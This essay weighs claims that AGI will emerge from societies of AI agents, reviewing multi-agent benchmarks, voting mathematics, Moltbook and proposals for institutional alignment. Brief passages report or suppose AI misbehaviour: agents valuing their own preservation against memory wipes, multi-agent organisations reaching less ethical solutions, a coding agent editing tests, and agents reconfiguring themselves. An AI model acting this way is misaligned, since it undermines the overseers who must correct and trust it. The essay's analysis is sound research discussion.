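According to Neely, the September essay relies on the observation that the best current AI agents are frameworks that divide work among several models. The line he quotes about an agent being a "multitude" therefore refers to an assembly of parts. In the March paper, the multitude was mainly a set of perspectives that a judge model read into a text. The September version is better supported because anyone with access to the software can list an agent's parts.

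Gorbachev (2026), in *Compound Agents Agenda*, a post on LessWrong, writes that a current agent can include a model, a router that picks the next model or step, a harness, the history of past interactions and blocks of reasoning. He asks which of these an agent would treat as itself. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would try to preserve and improve themselves, and many threat models still start from that prediction. If the "self" is the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, then replacing the harness doesn't threaten it, but if it includes the history, wiping the memory might count as an attack. Gorbachev notes that few researchers have run experiments on this.

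But many parts don't by themselves make a society. A model doesn't cooperate with a memory file or a search tool the way two people cooperate, just as a cook doesn't cooperate with a recipe book.

### Where the intelligence is

According to the passage Neely quotes about rules, procedures and precedents, a network's intelligence lies in its scaffold. In his own summary of the essay, Neely adds that a harness can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model. Gorbachev also sees agents as compound, but writes that most of their capability lies in the model's weights.

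These two opinions are compatible. Suppose a weak model scores 20 on a test alone and 50 in a good scaffold, while a strong model scores 45 alone and 75 in the same scaffold. The weak model in the scaffold beats the strong model alone, 50 to 45, as Bratton and colleagues would expect. But replacing the weak model with the strong one inside the scaffold adds 25 points, nearly as much as the 30 the scaffold adds to either model, and a scaffold without a model scores nothing. It makes sense to ask how much improving the model or the scaffold would raise the score, but not which of them contains the intelligence.

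Having a scaffold is also not the same as having collective intelligence. *When humans and agents form a collective* (Di Berardino, 2026) proposes a framework for studying lasting teams of people and AI. It separates how a system is set up, how its members work together, and whether the group has a general ability across many kinds of task. Building a feature into one component doesn't establish that the team has the corresponding feature. For instance, an agent may have a module for modelling its partners, but the team may still coordinate badly because nobody acts on the module's output. By this standard, the rules in a scaffold are evidence only about the set-up. To show collective intelligence, researchers would have to measure the group itself on varied tasks, much as Woolley and colleagues did with people.

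### Roles that anyone can fill

The essay also claims, in Neely's paraphrase, that performance doesn't depend directly on who or what fills a role, whether a person, an AI system or a group of both. The March paper made a similar point with a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. It said that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to carry out the role. That ability is important because a court with well-defined roles still gives bad judgments if its judge is incompetent.

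Outcomes in real courts depend heavily on who fills the role of judge, even when every judge is qualified. In 2007 Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared decisions by American immigration judges. In the Miami court, under the same rules, a Colombian applicant for asylum had an 88 per cent chance of success before one judge and a 5 per cent chance before another.

Neely accepts the claim for the quality of the output but not for accountability. He argues that anyone can fill a role, but a named person has to answer for the whole system. As a test, he suggests that boards of directors ask who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration tomorrow.

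The claim about roles is also hard to reconcile with the promise that future societies will mix people and machines. If performance doesn't depend on which of them does a job, employers have good reason to choose the cheaper, which will often be the machine. The March paper says that "humans remain in the loop", on the grounds that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself and so power must check power. This is a political argument that people should stay involved, and the evolutionary steps don't show that they will.

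The last task the essay sets its readers is to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" networks of agents and people. This part of the essay depends least on prediction, because such networks already exist. Even if AGI turns out to be a single model, someone has to decide who may change a scaffold and who is responsible when it fails. The March paper proposes governing these networks through institutional alignment, which would keep agents in line through roles and mutual checks and rely less on training each one.

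### From "almost certainly wrong" to "may arrive"

The March paper and the September essay differ in their predictions and in how confidently they state them. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* argues against the idea of the singularity, which it calls "almost certainly wrong", and never mentions AGI or symbiosis. Bratton and colleagues put both terms in the title of the September essay, and their summary says only that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents.

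Taken literally, these are very different degrees of confidence. A forecaster who thinks the single-mind picture is almost certainly wrong should give it perhaps a 5% chance, whereas "may" would fit a forecaster who gave societies of agents a 20% chance. The two views are compatible if the first AGI could be a single model while the longer explosion that follows will be social, and the wording of the September summary allows that reading. The change of authors may also have contributed to the difference. A week earlier, Manyika, who did not sign the March paper, had signed the Institute's introduction, which warns of losing control over self-improving systems.

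The September essay is bolder in one respect, though. The central sentence of the March paper predicts that the present leap will be plural, social and entangled with people if AI follows the path of earlier evolutionary transitions. The essay's one-line description drops the "if" and uses the words "will be no different". Editors often write such lines, so perhaps this one shouldn't be given too much weight, but it states the inference that both texts need.

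The softer wording undermines a policy conclusion in the March paper, which warns that the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". If AGI only *may* come as a society, it may also come as a single system, so preparing for that is not a mistake. In any case, a rule that limits how far AI systems can design their successors would apply to both a society of agents and a single machine, because Good's feedback loop can run in either.

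### Whether a social past implies a social future

Suppose that every past leap was social. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough first estimate of the chance that a pattern will continue when it has held in all n cases so far:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The March paper describes three leaps (primate groups, language, and writing with its institutions), for which the rule gives 4/5, or 80 per cent. Eight cases out of eight would give 90 per cent. These odds are good, but they don't justify the phrase "will be no different", and the calculation assumes that nobody picked the cases because they fitted.

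*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* describes an intelligence explosion as the emergence of "a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition". This excludes any leap that wasn't social, so its list of past explosions was probably selected to fit the thesis. The theory it cites, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's account of major transitions, includes the genetic code, which wasn't a union of independent individuals. Octopuses also complicate the thesis. They live mostly alone and hatch without parents to teach them, yet they have about 500 million neurons and can solve mazes and open jars. A defender can fairly reply that octopuses have never built on one another's discoveries, but that supports a narrower thesis, that knowledge accumulates only in societies.

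A more serious problem is that the reasons past leaps were social may not apply to software. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, has to pass through a birth canal, can't be copied, and loses what it has learned when its owner dies. The only way to get more thinking done was to add people, who had to communicate by speech, at about 39 bits per second according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages. Developers can choose to build societies of models, but they don't have to, because they can also enlarge a model, copy everything it has learned exactly, and train one network on the experience of thousands of running copies.

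Software has limits of its own. A model can process only so much text at once, bigger models cost more to run, and much useful information belongs to people and firms who won't hand it over to a single system. These are good reasons to expect many agents, and better ones than the precedent of primates, because they concern AI systems themselves. Genewein, in the same Institute's November essay, lists agent coordination as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and recursive self-improvement. All four could operate together, but the list doesn't imply that the next leap has to be social.

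### Cells, cultures and software

The argument also needs "social" to mean the same thing throughout, and it doesn't.

| Members | What connects them | What a member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in an animal | Shared genes and chemical signals | Very little; most soon die |
| People in a culture | Language, custom and law | Leave, join another society and have children there |
| Copies of one agent | Messages that a scaffold carries | Most of what any other copy can do |
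| Voices in a chain of thought | One network writing one text | Nothing; they exist only in the text |

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika add the patches of the brain's cortex, which they describe as a community. That usage has a long history in AI research. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used "society" in 1986 for a mind made of many small processes, which he also called agents. Minsky insisted that each agent do something so simple that it "needs no mind or thought at all", because explaining minds in terms of smaller minds would be circular. His theory is about how one person thinks.

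If "social" just means "made of interacting parts", then every past leap was social and the next will be too, but so was Good's machine, with its large artificial neural network, so the conclusion is safe but rules nothing out. The conclusion becomes interesting if "social" means that separate agents with their own information and interests deal with one another. But that meaning fits human cultures well, cells poorly and the voices in a trace not at all, so most of the supporting cases no longer support the conclusion.

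The biological findings on conflict even count against this argument. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* calls conflict "not a bug but a resource" and proposes building it into institutions. West and colleagues found that a group becomes a new individual only when its members have almost nothing left to fight over. The March paper recommends checks and balances for conflicts of interest, between government departments and companies for example, and these are the kind of conflict that the biologists mean and that breaks groups up. It is therefore hard to reconcile the two by saying that the paper means only disagreement about facts, which helps a group.

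The other feature is that a transition ends in a single individual. If AI followed that path to the end, its agents would become parts of one very capable whole. That outcome is closer to the singularity than to the city that Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas have in mind. A city's inhabitants remain separate individuals because they can leave, which is also why a city isn't a major transition by the strict definition.

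### What could count against the thesis

In September 2026, two weeks before the essay appeared and after OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. But if they were right, a single model would have reached AGI first, and the prediction that AGI would come through societies of agents would seem to have failed.

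A defender of the essay could easily disagree. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Changing the harness added 37 points, and if an agent is an assembly of models, memories and tools, Astra with the better harness was already a multitude. But no second agent took part, and the harness only gave one model access to its own earlier reasoning.

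With definitions this wide, hardly any result could count against the thesis. A model with a memory counts as an assembly, and the March paper describes even a model with neither memory nor tools as having a society debating inside it. The paper also says that the intelligence explosion "is already here", which would leave nothing to predict. The phrase "may arrive" is hard to refute too, because something that may happen may also not happen.

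Bratton and colleagues could narrow the claim so that evidence could disprove it. They could predict that the first AGI will need several agents with different information or training, and not count harnesses that only give a single model a memory or tools. They could also predict that the leading systems will run on models from different developers and answer to different people, which a market with one dominant supplier would disprove. This second prediction addresses control. A million copies of one model owned by a single company are many agents, but they provide none of the checks that plurality is meant to provide in the March paper, because the owner can change them all overnight.

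A third version concerns how a team's lead over its best member, at equal cost, changes as models improve. If intelligence comes from sociality, the lead should persist or grow. If teams mainly make up for the faults of weak models, it should shrink, as the centaurs' lead did in chess.

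## Do teams of agents outperform a single model?

Neely paraphrases the September essay as claiming that orchestration harnesses can often outperform single models that are nominally smarter. Whether they do depends heavily on the task and on what a study holds constant. A team usually uses more computing power than one model, so it may outperform it for that reason alone. A good harness can also improve the performance of a single agent, which would not be evidence for societies of agents.

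### Voting and shared mistakes

The simplest team is a committee that votes. Suppose that five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent, so that one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

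The committee of five is right 83.7 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 70 per cent of the time. Seven agents would reach 87.4 per cent and nine would reach 90.1. A single model that is right 85 per cent of the time beats the committee of five but loses to the committee of seven, so under these conditions adding agents can make up for lower individual accuracy. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time.

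The committee's gain in accuracy depends on its agents erring independently. If they all give the same answer, the committee stays at 70 per cent however large it is. Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. For example, they might all give the same answer on half the questions, and be right on 70 per cent of those, but err independently on the other half. Five agents would then reach about 77 per cent. An unlimited number could reach only 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 100 = 85 per cent, the same as the one better model.

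Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, because they all have the same misconceptions and gaps from their training data. Copies do vary a little, since a language model picks each word partly at random. Voting can exploit this variation when the model gives similar odds to a right answer and a wrong one, but not when it strongly favours the wrong one. Using different models has limited benefit, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models, found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

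Another way to make agents differ is to give them different roles and information. The blogger Pawel Jozefiak tested this on forecasting in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (2026). The diverse team won on nine of the 14 nights and had a slightly lower error than the clones, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.0225 against 0.0275. But giving the same fixed probability every time did as well as either team, so the contest hadn't measured any forecasting skill. The experiment was small, but larger studies could copy its check against a constant guess.

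### More agents or more computing?

The best-known successful team of agents is Anthropic's research tool, which the company described in June 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, quotes the description at length in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan and starts three to five subagents, each with its own objective and context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, which the lead agent combines.

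A team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

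However, the team used far more computing power. Anthropic found that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reports that token use alone explained about 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. This suggests that the team did better largely because it used more tokens.

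A defender of teams can reply that a single agent could not have used those tokens well. Its context window held 200,000 tokens, and everything it read took up space there. Each subagent starts with an empty window and passes on only what matters. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same reason for using them in programming: in a long session, every file read and every abandoned idea stays in the window, which slows the model down and raises the cost. This is a real advantage of dividing work, but it has more to do with memory than with agents exchanging views. It should shrink if models learn to handle longer texts or to discard what they no longer need.

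Anthropic has since become more cautious. According to its January 2026 guide, quoted by the developer panicdev in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (2026), some of its teams spent months building elaborate systems of agents, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. The blog gu-log (2026), discussing the same guide, describes the typical disappointment as about the same quality for five times the tokens. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that teams of agents are less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as they often do in programming.

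### A comparison at equal budgets

To find out what the agents themselves contribute, a study has to give the single agent and the team the same resources. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted this on a large scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied debate within one model. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran them on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, the same instructions and a matched budget for reasoning, in five arrangements:

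- a single agent
- an independent team, whose members worked separately and had their outputs joined together without a vote
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debated until they agreed
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion among the others

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst kinds of team. A change of +81 per cent in finance, for example, means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

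| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Work in a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
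| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent. Teams were neither better nor worse overall, but their results depended heavily on the task.

The records of individual runs show why. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in order and covered none of them in depth. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

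The extra conversation also left fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Each had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, or roughly 670 per turn for the single agent, 170 for the centralised team and 110 for the hybrid, which is hardly enough to think through a difficult step.

The budgets may not have been as equal as intended. The study's figures for successes per thousand tokens suggest that the teams that communicated used roughly three to five times as many tokens as the single agent, presumably because their messages came on top of the reasoning. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they still didn't outperform the single agent on average. But 4,800 tokens is only a few pages of text, and current agents often work for hours and write far more. With a larger budget, the overhead of coordination might matter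 less and the limits of a single context window more, which would help teams on big tasks.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the final answer was wrong. The independent team failed 63 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4 per cent. The independent team also doesn't test the voting example, because its agents didn't vote.

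The study's most important claim for the essay is that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. If so, teams would lose their advantage as models improve, as mixed teams of people and machines did in chess. The statistical support for this claim is weaker than the researchers suggest. It relies on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The single agent's score remained significant by itself, but this shows only that problems easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

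For software faults and command-line work, the rule correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but each result came from only 20 problems and had a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The office tasks were an exception to the rule, because the debating team did a little better than a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The rule may still be roughly right, since Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which teams also helped less as the underlying models improved. The strongest models Kim, Gu and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the experiment would need to be repeated with today's models before anyone relied on the figure of 45 per cent.

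### How large a team should be

Five agents form ten pairs that might need to exchange messages, and ten agents form 45. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, the latter more than 20 times the single agent's average. Among the team sizes tested, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a debating team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

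*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found a similar limit for building web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept rising throughout. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the result, so eight agents may be an efficient number for sharing the work without being the number that produces the best application.

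Amdahl's law, which limits how much copies can speed up a job when part of it must be done in order, comes from the study of many computers working together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that field as a theory of agent teams. According to Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), a summary of the version published in November, the speed-up from larger teams followed the classical laws and was limited by the structure of the task. The summary also reports that centralised and decentralised teams had the different weaknesses the theory predicts. In ordinary computing, a central coordinator can hold up the other computers, while computers without one may overwrite each other's work or act on out-of-date information.

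This theory treats team size as something to calculate, and it gives no reason to expect intelligence to keep growing with the number of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam similarly doubts that huge swarms of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

### How teams lose information they already have

Teams often fail even though one of their agents has what the team needs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined popular frameworks for building teams and found that they failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks, with models that are now old. A close reading of 150 records identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42 per cent of the failures came from poor instructions or system design, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes and 21 per cent from inadequate checking.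 A later version of the paper covers more than 1,000 records from seven frameworks and describes the gains from using teams as often minimal.

Better models don't automatically remove these problems, since a capable agent with the wrong instructions will carry out the wrong job well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions in medicine, programming, finance and other subjects. Most problems concerned how a group reached agreement or corrected itself, and fewer were simple mistakes in the first round. Many errors appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers. For example, a correct agent might give in to a mistaken majority. A voting committee needs its members to make independent errors, and discussion makes their errors less independent. The study includes only failures, so it can't show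 how often discussion corrects a team's mistake.

Psychologists have a standard test for this problem, the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced for groups of people in 1985. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts it for language models. Suppose four agents must choose between suppliers A and B using five equally important facts. All four know the same two facts favouring A, and three of them each know a different fact favouring B. Together, the facts favour B by three to two, but every agent begins by preferring A. If the discussion stays on the facts they all know, the group will confidently choose A.

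In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of this kind in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that groups of four agents from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs. A single agent given all the evidence was right nearly every time.

This result matters more to the essay than a loss in Minecraft does, because pooling scattered knowledge is what a society is supposed to be good at. Still, a group that shares information badly may be the only option where firms won't give theirs to a single system. Groups of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were the one exception, choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Azhar and Warren don't know why, but the exception shows that groups of agents can pool what they know, and whether they do may depend on the quality of the individual model.

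Teams have also done well on tasks that are more like office work than exams. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an AI consultancy and an AI software team whose members had different roles and a common goal. Both organisations achieved business goals more effectively than a single agent but, according to Anthropic's account of the study, their solutions were less ethical. Some of the gain may therefore have come from doing things a single agent would have refused to do.

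### What a scaffold adds to one agent

The evidence supports the essay's claim about harnesses better than its claim about societies. The clearest example is still ARC-AGI-3, on which a better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these later figures from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

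The older model with a good harness beat the newer model in the standard set-up by almost 30 points, as Bratton and colleagues would expect. Upgrading the model without changing the set-up added less than eight points. But each system had only one agent, and the harness preserved that agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test whether teams of agents outperform a single model.

A fair test would therefore compare one agent in a basic set-up, the same agent with the best available memory and tools, and a team with the same memory, tools and budget. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the scaffold, and comparing the last two would show the effect of having several agents. The ARC-AGI-3 results measure something like the scaffold effect, which was large. Kim, Gu and colleagues held tools and instructions constant and measured something like the effect of having several agents.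 They found an average effect close to zero, with large gains on work that divides naturally.

The scaffold's contribution may not last in its present form either. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to organise agents carefully, much as they build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he admits he was wrong, because the models have learned to organise the work themselves. He compares this with earlier techniques, such as elaborate chains of prompts, that became less valuable once models could plan their own steps. If he is right, the skill of orchestration is moving from hand-written rules into the model's weights. There could then be more teams than ever, but the developer with the best single model would usually also have the best team.

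### The case for different minds

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, or models that approach problems in similar ways. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), a paper by two philosophers, argues that the real benefit comes from agents that approach a problem differently, and that teams of such agents are more likely to produce deep scientific breakthroughs than one superintelligent agent.

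"Artificial symbiotic intelligence" gives three reasons why a team of agents could outperform a single model. A diverse group considers a wider range of hypotheses. It is also slower to settle on a promising but wrong one. For decades, most researchers thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, and in the 1980s it turned out to be correct. Finally, a group can include both people who follow the evidence closely and people who make many wild guesses that are usually wrong, whereas one person will rarely do both.

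The first reason has a basis in a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They showed that, under certain conditions, a group of randomly chosen problem-solvers will beat a group of the best ones. In a small invented example of how this works, possible solutions lie in a row, each with a score, and a solver moves only to one with a higher score.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
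|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Agent A always looks two places ahead, and agent B three. Starting from position 0, A moves to position 2 and stops with a score of 5, because position 4 is worse. B moves to position 3 and stops with a score of 3. If they take turns, A moves to position 2, B continues to position 5, and A then reaches position 7, with a score of 10. Two copies of A, the better solver, would still stop at position 2 with a score of 5.

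The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's conclusion follows largely from its conditions. They guarantee that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool of solvers can improve on it. And when the pool is large enough, the "best" solvers are nearly identical, so they all get stuck in the same place and lose. This second feature makes the theorem fit AI unusually well, since a company that wants the best team is tempted to run many copies of its best model.

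Another condition is that everyone immediately recognises a better solution. In the example, B can see that position 5 scores higher and doesn't need to persuade A. The agents in the hidden-profile tests had no such scores, and they often failed to recognise which facts were important. Diverse teams should therefore do best where someone can easily check an answer, such as by running a program or verifying a proof. They should have more trouble with strategy or medicine, where it is hard to tell a good unconventional idea from a bad one.

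The evidence so far is mixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 combinations of different models on web searches. Teams that combined models under an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In debating teams, combining models raised scores by two points, mostly because of the stronger member. Azhar and Warren report that in their own experiment, blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

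Singer and Garzino Demo can answer that their case isn't about current teams, which they think lack real diversity. Pitre and colleagues also found that teams often agree too early and ignore a correct minority, as Singer and Garzino Demo would expect of agents that think alike. But three months after Singer and Garzino Demo wrote, OpenAI's model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Groups may still be better at reaching breakthroughs, but one model can clearly reach some by itself.

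### Agents left to their own devices

Tests with fixed tasks might miss abilities that appear only when agents interact for weeks. The longest-running public experiment is the AI Village, which the group AI Digest started in April 2025. Four agents, each with its own computer and access to a shared chat, had 30 days to raise money for charity. They set up a fundraising page, promoted it on social media and collected about $2,000. Later that year the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, where 23 people came to hear a story the agents had written.

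Both results were impressive for 2025, but people helped a good deal. Viewers could give advice in the chat, and a human volunteer ran the event in the park. The Village is evidence of what agents can do in the open, but the organisers didn't give a single agent the same 30 days and audience, so nobody can tell whether four agents achieved more than one would have.

A much larger case is Moltbook, the social network for agents that the March paper treats as an early glimpse of the future. It opened in January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to be founding religions, discussing their own consciousness and plotting against people. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) counts 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments in the first twelve days.

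Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) investigated how much of this the agents had done without prompting. Most ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person who keeps stepping in makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes would give a value of about 0.02, while gaps of 2, 90, 5 and 240 minutes would give one above 1. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human involvement. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments.

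Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote a post, because an agent might also be reacting to events. But Li's results leave little reason to treat the famous episodes as a culture that a society of machines developed spontaneously. People probably started much of it, and many readers mistook human influence for the agents' own.

Some agents did act by themselves. Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, describes three whose timing rules out human control. They wrote about their own memory files and the limits of their software, then changed their configuration based on what they concluded. Agents on Moltbook also borrowed from Islamic scholarship the practice of recording who passed a saying on to whom, and used it to check whether new skills and stored memories were trustworthy. This is an inventive use of human culture, and useful on a network where anyone might plant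 a malicious file. But Lewis doesn't compare the agents with a single model working alone, so we can't tell from the study whether the network made them more capable.

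## Rules and institutions for societies of agents

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas ask developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents themselves. They call this institutional alignment, and argue that human societies rely less on individual virtue than on courts, markets and bureaucracies, which keep working as people come and go.

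They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a model to behave well. People choose the better of two answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas liken this to a parent correcting a child, and consider it "fundamentally dyadic and unable to scale to billions of agents".

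That criticism is half right. The people who compare answers see one model respond to one user, so their feedback doesn't cover interactions between agents, such as forty agents settling on a price. But the number of agents isn't an obstacle, because a billion copies of a model all inherit training that the developer did once, and AI systems can already supply much of the feedback.

The March paper uses the example of a courtroom, where roles largely restrict what each person can do. A prosecutor gathers evidence but cannot pass sentence, and a jury decides the facts but sees only the evidence that the judge admits. These limits make it harder for one bad participant to decide the outcome alone. Software can enforce such limits more strictly than a court can, because an agent acting as judge may have no access to the prosecution's files.

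Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas want governments to run AI systems with values of their own, such as transparency and due process, to check the systems of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might examine whether another branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would check the government's in return. Without such systems, they say, a financial regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI-assisted traders. They are right that people alone could not keep up. But mutual checks work only if the systems make different mistakes, and two departments that rent the same model will miss the same problems.

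"Artificial symbiotic intelligence" cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom on rules and institutions. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined how communities manage shared resources. In one of her cases, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, used to fight over the best spots. They began drawing lots for named spots each September, and every boat then moved along one spot each day, so all of them got a turn at the good ones. A crew in the wrong spot would soon meet the crew whose turn it was, so the fishers enforced the rule just by going to work, without first having to become less greedy.

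In the passage Neely quotes from the September essay, the network that people must govern includes agents, people and "the systems that connect them." If a network's intelligence lies in its scaffold, as Bratton and colleagues hold, whoever edits the scaffold changes both what the network can do and what it is allowed to do. For example, a company that lets its coding agent edit the tests to save time has removed a rule that nobody outside the company knew about.

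### Markets with limits

Two papers from Google DeepMind, by largely the same team, describe such rules in much more detail. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a possible future in which agents trade with one another on behalf of people and firms. They call a set of linked markets of this kind a sandbox economy, and call it permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large and very permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people act together to prevent it.

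Their warning example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging and most of the loss reversed within about half an hour. If agents had their own currency and could exchange it for ordinary money only through controlled channels, a crash among them might do less damage to the wider economy. The team concedes that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to book real hotels and pay real suppliers.

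A separate currency would also allow each user to start with the same amount. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed that people with equal budgets should bid for resources until nobody would prefer anyone else's share, including any leftover money. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. Suppose each has 100 credits, and the place is worth 30 credits to the first user and 50 to the second. The second assistant can pay the first 40 credits to stand aside. Both users are then better off by 10 credits, since the first receives 40 for giving up a place she valued at 30, and the second pays 40 for a place he valued at 50. The first user can spend her 40 credits on something that matters more to her.

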